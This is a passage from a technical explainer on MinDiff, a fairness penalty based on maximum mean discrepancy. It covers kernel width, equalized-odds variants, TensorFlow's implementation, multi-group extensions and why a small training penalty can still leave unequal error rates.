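Because the formula gives the best f for every batch, there is no second set of parameters to train in alternation with the predictor's, and the adversary cannot fall behind the predictor. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (2015) had already made the same substitution in image generation for this reason, replacing the discriminator, which is the adversary in such systems, with MMD. According to *Inductive Moment Matching* (2025), also on image generation, the resulting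 objective is stable in practice, but a trained adversary might still perform better with the right optimiser and training scheme. A neural network can learn which differences matter, whereas the kernel width fixes in advance which differences the MMD adversary detects easily.

### The score gradient and the kernel width

The score gradient is the slope of w, up to a constant. For person j in group 1 and person i in group 0:

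∂MMD²/∂yⱼ = (2/n) w′(yⱼ)

∂MMD²/∂xᵢ = −(2/m) w′(xᵢ)

For the Gaussian kernel, the slope of k(s, z) with respect to s is −2(s − z)/l² × k(s, z). Gradient descent therefore moves each score towards nearby scores in the other group and away from nearby scores in its own. (The chain rule then carries these gradients into the model's parameters.) For the same four people, the gradients are:

| Group | Score | Gradient at l = 0.1 | Gradient at l = 0.5 |
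|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.004 | −0.84 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −4.05 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.05 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.84 |

A positive gradient means training lowers the score. At both widths, the penalty lowers group 1's scores and raises group 0's. The four gradients sum to zero, as they always do for MMD, because shifting everyone's score by the same amount leaves all the distances unchanged. The penalty alone therefore pushes one group's scores up as strongly, in total, as it pushes the other's down, and only the primary loss favours low scores for people with label 0. If one group is much smaller in the batch, its members' scores get a proportionally larger push on average.

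The person who scores 0.4 is the most likely of the four to be a false positive. At l = 0.1, the penalty barely affects this score. Once the two scores of 0.2 have cancelled, the only remaining pull comes from the score of 0.1, three kernel widths away, and its gradient is:

(0.3/l²) × exp(−0.09/l²)

This equals 0.004 at l = 0.1 and 0.84 at l = 0.5. It peaks at about 1.2 when l = 0.3, the distance between the two scores.

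A large penalty can therefore come with almost no gradient. Suppose one group's scores are 0.5 and 0.5 and the other's are 0.1 and 0.9. At l = 0.1, MMD² is 1.50, but the gradient at the score of 0.9 is only about 0.00001. At l = 0.5, that gradient is 1.44. Real batches are usually less extreme, because other people's scores fill the space in between.

Very wide kernels have a different problem. When l is much larger than the distances between scores, k(x, y) is close to 1 − (x − y)²/l², and the formula reduces to:

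MMD² ≈ 2(μ₁ − μ₀)²/l²

This depends only on the means, so the penalty, like correlation, misses differences between score distributions with the same mean. At l = 5, MMD² between the scores {0.5, 0.5} and {0.1, 0.9} is about 0.0001. The theorem still holds because the value is not exactly zero, but the value is too small to influence training.

Researchers outside fairness have met both problems when using MMD to move points from one shape to another. In *E-ROBOT* (2025), distant points got stuck with a narrow kernel, while a kernel about twice as wide kept them moving but did not fully reproduce the target shape. *A Deterministic Sampling Method via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Flow with Adaptive Kernel* (2021) starts with a kernel width based on the median distance between points and narrows it as they settle. The same idea might help MinDiff, because the gap between the groups' scores changes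 during training but the kernel width usually stays fixed.

### The Adult experiment

Prost and colleagues compared the penalties on the same census data as Zhang and colleagues. Label 1 is again the higher income, so a false positive is a low earner whom the model classifies as a high earner. The model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on batches of 256 people. They tested the correlation penalty, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and MMD with a Laplace kernel. Both kernels used l = 0.1. For each penalty, they tried a range of weights and averaged the results of twenty training runs per weight.

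Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, with an FPR gap of 12 points between men and women. At small weights, all three penalties behaved alike. At larger weights, MMD brought the gap below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. The two MMD kernels gave similar results. The correlation penalty never got the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to 65% as the gap narrowed.

About 76% of people in the data earn less than $50,000, so a program that predicted "low earner" for everyone would beat the model's 65% accuracy and have no FPR gap. By this point, the correlation penalty was damaging the model rather than trading accuracy for fairness. Prost and colleagues suspect that correlation fails because it doesn't match the full distributions. Its insensitivity to scale may also contribute. Squeezing all the scores closer together reduces MMD but leaves the correlation unchanged, so a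 model can't reduce a heavy correlation penalty that way. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

It also did not include an adversary. On the same data, but with a different model and starting point, Zhang and colleagues had reduced a smaller FPR gap to half a point and narrowed the FNR gap, while losing 1.5 points of accuracy. MMD does make a good trade-off easier to reach, but these figures give no reason to think that it achieves a better one than an adversary that trains successfully.

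The improvement also depends on comparing people with the same label. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied MMD to a network's internal representations of men and women in the Adult data, without separating them by label. Over ten splits of the data, the demographic parity gap fell from 16.5 points to 2.5, but the gap in true positive rates roughly doubled from 8.4 points.

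### Choosing the kernel width

Prost and colleagues also varied the kernel width l at penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy declined slightly as l fell from 10 to 0.1, then dropped sharply at smaller values. The FPR gap was smallest at intermediate values of l. The best compromise between accuracy and the FPR gap lay between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores, and they propose setting l to that standard deviation as a general rule.

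The formulas above account for most of this pattern. At l = 10, a difference of 0.15 between the groups' means adds only 0.00045 to MMD², so the penalty hardly changes the loss even with a weight of 5. At very small widths, every pair of distinct scores counts as dissimilar, so the model can reduce the penalty only by giving people from different groups almost identical scores, which is hard to do without losing accuracy.

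Google's documentation for TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.GaussianKernel* also recommends the standard deviation of the predictions as a first guess for the width, which defaults to 0.1. The rule is based on one dataset, though, and the standard deviation changes as the model trains. If most people score near 0.02 and the classifier flags those above 0.5, a width equal to the standard deviation could leave the few high scores almost unaffected, like the 0.4 in the example.

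Other evidence suggests that results are less sensitive to kernel width in some settings. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a related kernel measure of dependence on a dataset of face images. Over widths from 2 to 10, the penalty reduced the demographic parity gap by 53% to 65%. The type of kernel mattered more than it had for Prost and colleagues, since a Laplace kernel at the same penalty weight reduced the gap by only 33%. *FairSplit* tested a much narrower range of widths than the Adult study and didn't measure error rates.

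### Two industrial systems and a public example

Prost and colleagues then applied MMD to two Google systems, one of which was the fixed-recall classifier mentioned earlier. In that classifier, the protected group's FPR was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, and neither penalty affected performance on the main task. This is a large improvement, but people in the protected group were still almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The researchers don't report the ratio without a penalty or the number of training runs, so it is unclear how much the correlation penalty had achieved or how much of the difference was due to chance.

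The other system recommended items to users by predicting which ones they would click. Fairness was measured by pairwise ranking accuracy, which is how often the model ranks an item the user clicked above one the user didn't. The gap is the difference in this accuracy between pairs where the clicked item belongs to the sensitive group and pairs where it doesn't. The penalty discourages the difference between the two items' scores from depending on the difference between their group labels. The correlation version reduced the total gap by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. Live tests showed no effect on the system's overall performance.

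When Google released the library, it also published a smaller demonstration with code, *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020). Misherghi and Greenspan trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and compared its FPR on comments that mention different religions. Training with MMD reduced the FPR gap between the worst-affected group and the majority from 2.4 points to 0.6, at a threshold chosen to keep the overall FPR about the same. They present the example as a walkthrough of the method and didn't tune the settings.

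Google has since archived the TensorFlow repository that contains MinDiff. The repository was last updated in March 2023. The method doesn't depend on that code, and researchers still use MinDiff as a baseline. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), for example, compares fairness methods for closed language models and includes its own implementation of MinDiff with MMD.

### Alternatives to MMD

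Some newer penalties compare the same score distributions without the fading gradient. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence that Liu and colleagues propose uses the same three average similarities as MMD, but adds and subtracts their logarithms. When one group's scores are 0.5 and 0.5, the other's are 0.1 and 0.9, and the kernel width is 0.1, its gradient at the score of 0.9 is about 80, while MMD's is about 0.00001. The new penalty can therefore still move distant scores, although a gradient that large could cause other problems. In their experiments on the Adult data, the new penalty had a smaller true-positive-rate gap than MMD, but they applied it to predictions and MMD to internal representations, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

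The Wasserstein distance, which needs no kernel, measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. *findr* (2026), a method for credit scoring, computes it by sorting each group's scores and comparing them by rank. In the four-person example, 0.1 pairs with 0.2 and 0.2 pairs with 0.4, so the average distance is 0.15. If the penalty is this average, its gradient with respect to the 0.4 score is 0.5, however far that score lies above the one it is paired with.

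## Applying the penalty to equal opportunity, equalized odds and several groups

MMD compares two sets of scores without using true labels. The developer uses the labels beforehand to choose whose scores to compare, and this choice determines which fairness criterion the penalty promotes.

| Criterion | People whose scores the penalty compares | Rate it aims to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Those with label 0 | FPR |
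| Equalized odds | Those with label 0 and, separately, those with label 1 | FPR and FNR |
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Share flagged |

It is easy to select examples with the wrong label. TensorFlow's guide to preparing the data aims to close an FNR gap between men and women in the Adult data, where label 1 is the higher income. Its first piece of code correctly selects high earners, but the second, which it presents as equivalent, selects low earners. A developer who copied the second would penalise the FPR gap instead and would get no error message.

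Comparing the scores of whole groups, without separating people by label, penalises differences in base rates, so even a perfect classifier incurs a penalty when those rates differ. In the Adult test data, 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners. If a classifier scored every high earner 1 and every low earner 0, the MMD² between all men and all women would be about 2 × 0.19² = 0.072 at a kernel width of 0.1, while the equalized-odds penalty would be zero.

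### The loss for equalized odds

The loss has one penalty for each label, each with its own weight:

L_P + λ₀ MMD²(label 0) + λ₁ MMD²(label 1)

Neither penalty can be negative, so a gap among people with one label can't cancel a gap among people with the other. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves only the equal opportunity penalty.

The difficulty of satisfying both penalties depends on the direction of the gaps. In the worked example, group 1 has more false alarms and fewer misses than group 0, so lowering all of group 1's scores narrows both gaps. If group 1 had more false alarms and more misses, the penalties would push its label-0 scores down and its label-1 scores up. The model would then have to separate the two labels better in group 1 or worse in group 0. When the features for group 1 are poor, making group 0's predictions worse may be the only way to close the gaps.

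*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* uses a simpler version of this loss as a comparison method. It adds the gap in average score among label-1 examples to the gap among label-0 examples, with equal weights. Because it compares only averages, it can miss differences in the shape of the distributions, as the correlation penalty can. The study also tests the sum of this penalty and one for demographic parity. When base rates differ, this sum can reach zero only if the model fails to separate the labels on average. A group's average score is its base rate times its label-1 average, plus the remaining share times its label-0 average. If both label averages match across groups but the base rates differ, the overall averages can match only when the label-1 and label-0 averages are equal.

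Equalized odds also needs more data than demographic parity. Demographic parity splits a sample by group, whereas equalized odds splits it by group and label, as *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) points out, so the estimate depends on four smaller cells. TensorFlow's guide uses a sample of 9,768 people from the Adult data, including 2,063 high-earning men and 385 high-earning women. A random batch of 128 would contain about 27 of these men and 5 of these women. The relevant examples can be much rarer in content moderation. If 1% of items break a rule and 5% of those concern the sensitive group, such an item would turn up about once in 16 batches.

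A rare label counts as much in the penalty as a common one, because each MMD² averages over its own cell. High earners are a quarter of TensorFlow's sample, but with λ₀ = λ₁, a difference between the groups' score distributions adds as much to the penalty among high earners as the same difference does among low earners. Each of the five women in the batch would also have a large influence on the update. If the rare cell makes training erratic, the developer can reduce λ₁ separately, but must then tolerate a larger FNR gap.

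### One training step in the TensorFlow library

TensorFlow's Model Remediation library avoids nearly empty cells by drawing the people for the penalty from separate datasets, one for each group. In the income example, one contains only high-earning women and the other only high-earning men. TensorFlow's *Integrating MinDiff without MinDiffModel* gives the code for a full training step:

1. The program takes 128 people from the ordinary training set, 32 from the dataset of women and 32 from the dataset of men.
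2. The model scores the 128 people, and cross-entropy compares their scores with their labels.
3. The same model scores the other 64 people, and MMD compares the women's scores with the men's.
4. The program multiplies the MMD loss by the penalty weight, which is 2 in this example, and adds it to the cross-entropy.
5. One gradient step changes all the parameters to lower the sum.

Step 3 must run while TensorFlow is recording operations for the gradient calculation, or the penalty will have no effect on the parameters. The 64 extra people contribute only to the penalty, although the ordinary training set may contain them too. They increase the number of examples in each step by half.

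TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.keras.MinDiffModel* documents the library's wrapper class, which accepts several penalties at once, each with its own data and weight. For equalized odds, a developer can supply one penalty for each label. Training then draws on five datasets, and the number of extra examples per step rises from 64 to 128.

### Group labels in training and in use

During training, only the comparison datasets need group labels, because only the MMD term uses group membership. The finished model doesn't use the labels, and the library can save it without the penalty. If someone passes comparison data to the model at prediction time, the model doesn't use it, as TensorFlow demonstrates. The developer still needs group labels on a test set to measure the error rates.

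Those labels must be reasonably accurate. TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* warns that the method won't work well if the developer can't reliably tell who belongs to the sensitive group. Random errors weaken the penalty. If 20% of the people in each dataset really belong to the other group, the difference between the two score distributions shrinks to 60% of its true size, and MMD², which scales with the square of that difference, shrinks to 36%. A larger penalty weight can make up for this, but it also amplifies the noise.

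### Noise from small samples

The MMD² of a batch reflects chance differences between the people in it as well as real differences between the groups. Suppose the classifier gives everyone with label 0 a score of either 0 or 1, and the FPRs are 5% and 15%, as in the worked example. The real gap contributes 0.02 to MMD² at a narrow kernel width. Chance adds to this, by an amount that depends on how many people the batch contains:

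| From group 0 | From group 1 | Average amount added by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 0.0007 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.011 |
| 27 | 5 | 0.055 |

With five people from group 1 in a batch, chance adds more than twice as much as the gap itself. Even with 32 people from each group, group 0 would have at least as many false positives as group 1 in about one batch in eight. In those batches, the penalty pushes in the wrong direction or hardly at all.

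Averaging over many steps removes some of this noise, but it can't correct a small dataset that happens to be unrepresentative. To supply 32 high-earning women for every ordinary batch, the program would have to use each of the 385 about six times per pass through the data. The TensorFlow team considers 385 too few and raises the number to 1,179 by taking women from the full Adult training data. It says MinDiff has worked well with 5,000 examples in each of the two comparison datasets, though the number needed varies with the model and data.

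### The state of the library

TensorFlow published the archived library's last release, version 0.1.7.1, in May 2022. The published output of the toxicity demonstration comes from a July 2024 run on TensorFlow 2.15.1. TensorFlow 2.16 moved to Keras 3, a new version of the interface that MinDiff's wrapper class extends. A user reported on GitHub, in *TensorFlow 2.16 / Keras 3 have undocumented breaking API changes*, that the move broke existing code. The report doesn't mention MinDiff, but developers who use the package will probably have to stay on an older version of TensorFlow. The alternative is to write the penalty directly into the training loop, which takes only a few lines on top of the MMD formula.

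### Several groups

The simplest way to handle several groups is to merge them. In its toxicity demonstration, TensorFlow puts non-toxic comments that mention Judaism or Islam into one dataset and compares them with non-toxic comments that mention only Christianity. It leaves out other religions because they have too few examples. Merging reduces computation, but it can hide differences within the merged dataset. If half of the merged comments had an FPR of 2% and the other half 8%, their combined FPR would be 5%, the same as that of a majority group with an FPR of 5%.

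Giving each group its own penalty avoids this problem but takes more work, especially when a system also contains several classifiers. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that flag an item if any of their classifiers flags it. A forum might hide comments this way, using separate classifiers for toxicity, insults and identity attacks. The aim is equal opportunity for the overall decision. That decision isn't a differentiable function of the separate scores, and different teams may own the classifiers, so the researchers penalised each classifier separately.

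The direct extension of MinDiff needs one penalty for each combination of classifier and group, so three classifiers and four groups need 12 penalties. If each penalty uses 64 extra examples, these add 768 examples to an ordinary batch of 128. A hundred classifiers and two groups would need 12,800 extra examples. Atwood and colleagues propose two changes that keep the number of extra examples constant.

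Task-overconditioning makes every classifier's penalty compare the same comments, those that break no rule. Ordinarily, the penalty on the insult classifier would compare all comments that aren't insults, including some that break other rules. Only comments that break no rule can be false positives of the overall system, so restricting the penalty to them fits the overall goal more closely.

It still doesn't guarantee that goal. Atwood and colleagues prove that if no two classifiers flag the same item, and each classifier's FPR on these comments is equal across groups, then the overall FPR is equal too, because it is the sum of the separate ones. But real classifiers do flag some of the same items. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of acceptable comments in each group. If they flag the same comments in group 0 and different ones in group 1, the overall FPR is 10% for group 0 and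 20% for group 1.

Group-interleaving picks one group at random for each batch and computes the penalty only for that group. Over many batches, the average gradient of the penalty is the same as if every batch included every group, apart from a constant factor that the penalty weight can absorb. However, the gradient varies more from step to step.

Atwood and colleagues tested the combination, which they call MinDiff-IO, on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. They used three labels and four groups, with five training runs at each penalty weight. MinDiff-IO and the full set of 12 penalties gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and the FPR gap. Both did better than a single classifier trained with MinDiff to predict whether a comment broke any of the three rules.

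The second test used a real system for enforcing product policy. Such systems have between 10 and 1,000 rules, and this one had two groups with high FPRs. The full set of penalties was too slow to run. Each figure below is a percentage of its value without any penalty. AUCPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the classifiers detect violations.

| | Training speed | AUCPR | FPR ratio, Group 1 | FPR ratio, Group 2 |
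|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-overconditioning only | 60% | 96% | 66% | 79% |
| Both changes | 86% | 96% | 65% | 83% |

Interleaving cut the loss of speed from 40% to 14% with little effect on the other measures. The final system's fairness is harder to judge because Atwood and colleagues give no absolute ratios. Group 1's ratio would have ended at 1.3 if it started at 2, but above 3 if it started at 5. The only evidence that the shortcut matches the full method comes from Civil Comments, with 12 penalties, because the full method was never run on the larger system.

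Task-overconditioning suits equal opportunity when violations are rare, because most items then break no rule and so qualify for the penalty. If violations are common, too few examples may qualify. Extending the method to equalized odds would be difficult because an FNR penalty would need examples that do break rules, and these are scarce in the systems where the method works best.

MinDiff-IO also does not account for intersections, such as comments about people who are both Black and transgender. The number of intersections grows exponentially with the number of groups, and very few of the researchers' examples had more than one group label. *MIFair* (2026) covers intersectional groups and more than two classes with a different penalty, based on the mutual information between predictions and group membership. It also estimates its penalty from small batches, so small intersections still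 make the estimate noisy.

### Classifiers built on language models

A language model can classify a text without any training for the task, for example when asked whether a comment is toxic. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), Atwood and several colleagues measured the error rates of two kinds of classifier built on Google's PaLM 2 S, using about 405,000 training comments from Civil Comments. The first kind prompts the model for a yes or no and computes a score from the probabilities of the two answers. The second is a logistic regression trained on the activations of the model's last layer, known as embeddings. The table shows the FPR for comments that mention a group, divided by the FPR for the corresponding majority group, before any attempt to reduce the gap.

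| Group mentioned | Prompted classifier | Classifier trained on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The trained classifier was more accurate overall but had wider gaps in both directions. The researchers then compared three ways to reduce the gaps:

- **MinDiff.** They added the MMD penalty on non-toxic comments to the loss of the logistic regression. The language model itself stayed fixed, so this is a much lighter form of fine-tuning than retraining the whole network. The prompted classifier has no training step, so MinDiff can't be applied to it.
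- **Post-processing.** They trained a second, small model whose output adjusts the original score. Its loss combines the same MMD penalty with a term that keeps the adjusted scores close to the original ones. This works for both classifiers, and it doesn't need to know the group in use.
- **Prompting.** They added a request to be as fair as possible, in three versions. One was general, one mentioned religious groups and one named the group in question.

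On the classifier trained on embeddings, MinDiff generally gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the FPR ratio. Post-processing came second, and it also reduced the gaps of the prompted classifier without much loss of accuracy. Since both methods use the same penalty, MinDiff's advantage probably comes from changing the classifier itself rather than correcting its output. Prompting did worst, and even with the added requests, the FPRs for comments mentioning Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% above the rate for those mentioning Christians. This isn't surprising, because a prompt acts on one comment at a time and gives the model no information about error rates across groups. But the researchers tried only a few prompts on one 2023 model, and a current model might respond differently.

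The post-processing model trained on PaLM 2 S also reduced the gap when the researchers applied it to the larger PaLM 2 L, though with a greater loss of accuracy. For this test, its input came from a separate, public text-embedding model, so it needed only output probabilities from the language model.

In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao show how to use MinDiff with closed language models. They ask the language model to predict both the label and the group, then use its answer probabilities as features to train a network with one hidden layer and the MinDiff penalty. The penalty's gradients pass only through this small network, so the method works with GPT-4o, whose internals are not public, as well as with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. They apply it to equal FPRs, equal true positive rates, equalized odds and demographic parity. The finished system doesn't need anyone's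 recorded group, but it does guess the group from the input.

They tested MinDiff and two other fairness methods on five datasets, with five runs per configuration. Training with these methods generally gave better trade-offs than training on the same features without one. For the open models, features from the answers also worked better than embeddings, probably because there was little training data. Adult had only 2,000 training examples, and the answers gave 4 features per person, while the smaller Llama model's embeddings gave 4,096. Leaving out the group predictions usually made the results worse, but it made no difference on COMPAS, probably because the models could barely infer a defendant's race from the other facts.

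## Why a small penalty in training can leave unequal errors in use

MinDiff lowers a penalty computed from a classifier's scores on training data. The people being classified are affected by its error rates on new cases, at whatever threshold the developer has set. The penalty can shrink to almost nothing while those error rates still differ widely between groups, even when every gradient exists and training runs smoothly.

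### Networks that memorise their training data

A large enough neural network can fit its training examples perfectly. It then scores everyone with label 1 close to 1 and everyone with label 0 close to 0, whichever group they belong to. The two groups' scores therefore match within each label, and the MMD penalty is close to zero. On new cases, the same network might miss 10% of the people with label 1 in one group and 50% in the other. If its scores on those people are also close to 0 or 1, the MMD² between the two groups would be 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 at a narrow kernel width. But training never uses those cases, so it can't correct the gap.

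The gradient also shrinks as scores approach 0 or 1. A binary classifier usually ends with a sigmoid function, which turns an unbounded number into a score s and has slope s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999, so any small difference that remains between the groups' scores has little effect on the parameters. The same is true of an adversarial penalty when the adversary receives the score and the true label.

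In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with MinDiff on two image datasets to close the gap in false negative rates between groups.

- **Waterbirds** is an artificial dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. Label 1 means a waterbird, and the background plays the part of the group. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a classifier that relies on the background misses those on land. The researchers passed the images through a fixed, pre-trained network and a random layer of 10 to 10,000 units, and trained only a logistic regression on top.
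- **CelebA** contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. Label 1 means blond hair, and the group is gender. Only 15% of the people are blond, and only 6% of those are men. Here the researchers trained the whole network and set its width, the number of channels in its first block, between 1 and 64.

The networks could fit the training data perfectly from a width of 400 on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA. The penalty weight λ ranged from 0 to 1.5, with ten runs per setting. On Waterbirds, heavier penalties substantially reduced the FNR gap in the smaller networks at a small cost in accuracy, and had no effect in the larger ones. The CelebA results were as follows:

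| Width | Test error, λ = 0 | Test error, λ = 1.5 | FNR gap, λ = 0 | FNR gap, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.74% | 5.47% | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 9 | 5.31% | 5.52% | 44.8 points | 42.4 points |
| 13 | 5.52% | 5.67% | 42.8 points | 43.1 points |
| 19 | 5.36% | 5.45% | 44.0 points | 41.3 points |
| 64 | 4.99% | 5.40% | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

The penalty reduced the gap by almost 12 points at width 5 but by only 1 point at width 64, a change well within the margin of error. Training curves support the memorisation explanation. In a large network, the primary loss and the FNR gap on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce. In a small network, the training gap stayed positive throughout.

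Memorisation probably explains only part of the remaining gap on CelebA, though. The gap fell about as much at width 19, where the network could memorise the data, as at width 9, where it couldn't. Even at width 5, a gap of 37 points remained. Blond men make up less than 1% of the photographs, so a random batch of 128 contains about one. If the penalty used such batches, sampling noise would have weakened it at every width.

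The problem also affects fairness penalties other than MMD. Veldanda and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cherepanova and colleagues that found several of these ineffective on large networks.

Penalties for demographic parity escape this argument. They compare whole groups, so even perfectly fitted scores incur a penalty when base rates differ, and the network can lower it only by fitting the labels less closely. (If the base rates in the training data are equal, this penalty vanishes as well.)

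A penalty that stays active can still be less effective on new cases than on the training data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS with three fairness penalties and compared the demographic parity gap on training data with the gap on test data. The two gaps differed noticeably, especially with few training examples, and in some cases the difference was twice as large as with ordinary training. A larger difference doesn't mean that the penalty made the classifier less fair, because a penalty can shrink the test gap while bringing the training gap even closer to zero.

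Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average difference. The bound grows with how much information the model retains about its training data and with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, this sum is 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.011 if they number 900 and 100. A small group therefore makes the training gap a less reliable guide, even in a large dataset.

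### Flooding and early stopping

If memorisation switches the penalty off, one remedy is to prevent it. Flooding, a technique that Ishida and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the primary loss L_P with:

|L_P − b| + b

The developer chooses the flood level b. While the primary loss L_P is above b, training proceeds as usual. Once L_P falls below b, the absolute value reverses the gradient, and the next step raises the loss again. L_P therefore stays close to b. At b = 0.1, a typical score for the correct label is about 0.90, where the sigmoid is almost 90 times as steep as at 0.999, so the penalty can still change the parameters.

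Early stopping ends training once the loss on separate validation data has risen for a set number of steps, ideally before the network has memorised the training examples. Another standard technique, weight decay, penalises large parameters.

To compare these techniques, Veldanda and colleagues gave each group its own threshold after training. They chose the pair of thresholds that gave the lowest error while keeping the FNR gap to 10 points or less. They call the resulting test error the fairness-constrained error. On CelebA, with λ = 1.5 wherever they used MinDiff, it was:

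| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay (0.001) | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

At width 64, early stopping and flooding lowered the error from 6.07% to 4.70% and 4.67%, respectively. Neither made much difference at width 5, where the network couldn't memorise the data. Early stopping worked only when the researchers monitored the primary loss. When they monitored the total loss, which includes the penalty, the error at width 64 was 6.80%. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only slightly, and early stopping and weight decay did best. Smaller batches helped only near the width at which the network was just wide enough to fit the data.

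These figures are weaker evidence for MinDiff than they may appear, because the tables include no network trained with flooding or early stopping but without MinDiff. Much of the improvement could have come from better generalisation alone. The penalty did seem to contribute in one case, with early stopping at width 64, where raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%.

The separate thresholds also do much to equalise the error rates. A lower fairness-constrained error means the corrected classifier is more accurate, but it doesn't show that flooding would close the gap between groups at a single threshold. Many developers choose MinDiff because they can't set thresholds by group. With thresholds set by group, plain MinDiff gave no benefit over threshold correction alone at any of the three widths.

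A developer could also compute the penalty on people who aren't in the ordinary training set. The network would never fit their labels directly, so their scores should take longer to become uninformative. Veldanda and colleagues didn't test this.

### Small penalties with large error gaps

Even on the same data, a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small gap in error rates. Consider three cases, each describing the scores of people with label 0, with a kernel width of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5:

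| Group 0 | Group 1 | MMD² | FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% score 0.9, the rest 0.1 | 3% score 0.9, the rest 0.1 | 0.0008 | 1% and 3% |
| All score 0.499 | All score 0.501 | 0.0008 | 0% and 100% |
| All score 0.10 | All score 0.13 | 0.17 | 0% and 0% |

The penalty in the last case is more than 200 times as large as in the first, even though the difference it penalizes affects nobody. This happens because a threshold is a step function, while the MMD adversary is limited to smooth functions of the score. An MMD of exactly zero means equal error rates at every threshold, but a small MMD does not limit the gap at any particular threshold.

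The second case is contrived, but the first resembles a classifier for rare policy violations. With 32 people from each group in a batch, chance would add about 0.0024 to MMD² on average, three times as much as the real difference. It would therefore be hard for MinDiff to remove a threefold ratio between the groups' FPRs. This may partly explain why the protected group's FPR was still 2.82 times the majority's in Google's fixed-recall classifier.

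Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the missing part the surrogate-fairness gap:

gap in decisions = gap in the smooth substitute + surrogate-fairness gap

Training lowers only the first term on the right. The original derivation is for demographic parity, but it also holds among people with the same label. The second term can be especially large when the substitute has no upper limit. Some methods use a person's distance from the decision boundary, so one person 100 units away counts as much as 100 people one unit away, even though that person receives only one decision. MinDiff has the advantage of using scores between 0 and 1, which avoid this problem.

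Yao and colleagues propose a modified sigmoid that follows the step more closely, and report that it generally improved fairness and stability on three datasets at similar accuracy. However, a closer fit leaves less gradient away from the boundary. One unit away, an ordinary sigmoid has a slope of about 0.2, but one ten times as steep has a slope of about 0.0005, so people whose decisions are not already close contribute almost no gradient.

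A penalty on the groups' losses has a similar weakness. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, penalise differences in cross-entropy between groups with the same label and argue that this approximately equalises true positive rates. The approximation can be poor. If everyone with label 1 in group 0 scores 0.6, while half of those in group 1 score 0.9 and half score 0.4, the average loss is 0.51 in both groups, but the true positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 are 100% and 50%.

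Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined methods that require a substitute for the gap to be close to zero. The simplest substitute replaces the step with a straight line, and so compares the groups' average raw outputs. Adding the same constant to every output leaves this comparison unchanged, but it moves people across the threshold and can turn a small gap into a large one. The shift also leaves MMD unchanged, and it can widen the gap unless the two distributions match exactly.

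Lohaus and colleagues then trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data. Tightening the limit on the linear substitute reduced the demographic parity gap for simple models but had no effect for complex ones. They argue that a complex model can meet the limit by greatly changing its outputs for a few people, which hardly alters the overall shares of decisions. They didn't test MMD, and bounded scores leave less room for such large changes, so the result only partly applies to MinDiff.

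The proposed remedy, SearchFair, adjusts the penalty weight according to the gap in actual decisions. With no penalty, the classifier favours one group, and with a heavy enough penalty it favours the other. SearchFair repeatedly halves the interval between these two weights until it finds one where the gap is close to zero. This is guaranteed to work only if the training problem is strongly convex, which it isn't for neural networks. The search also needs a penalty that can reverse which group is favoured, and MMD² can't do this because it penalises differences in both directions. A developer using MinDiff can still apply the idea by choosing λ based on error rates at the intended threshold, measured on held-out data.

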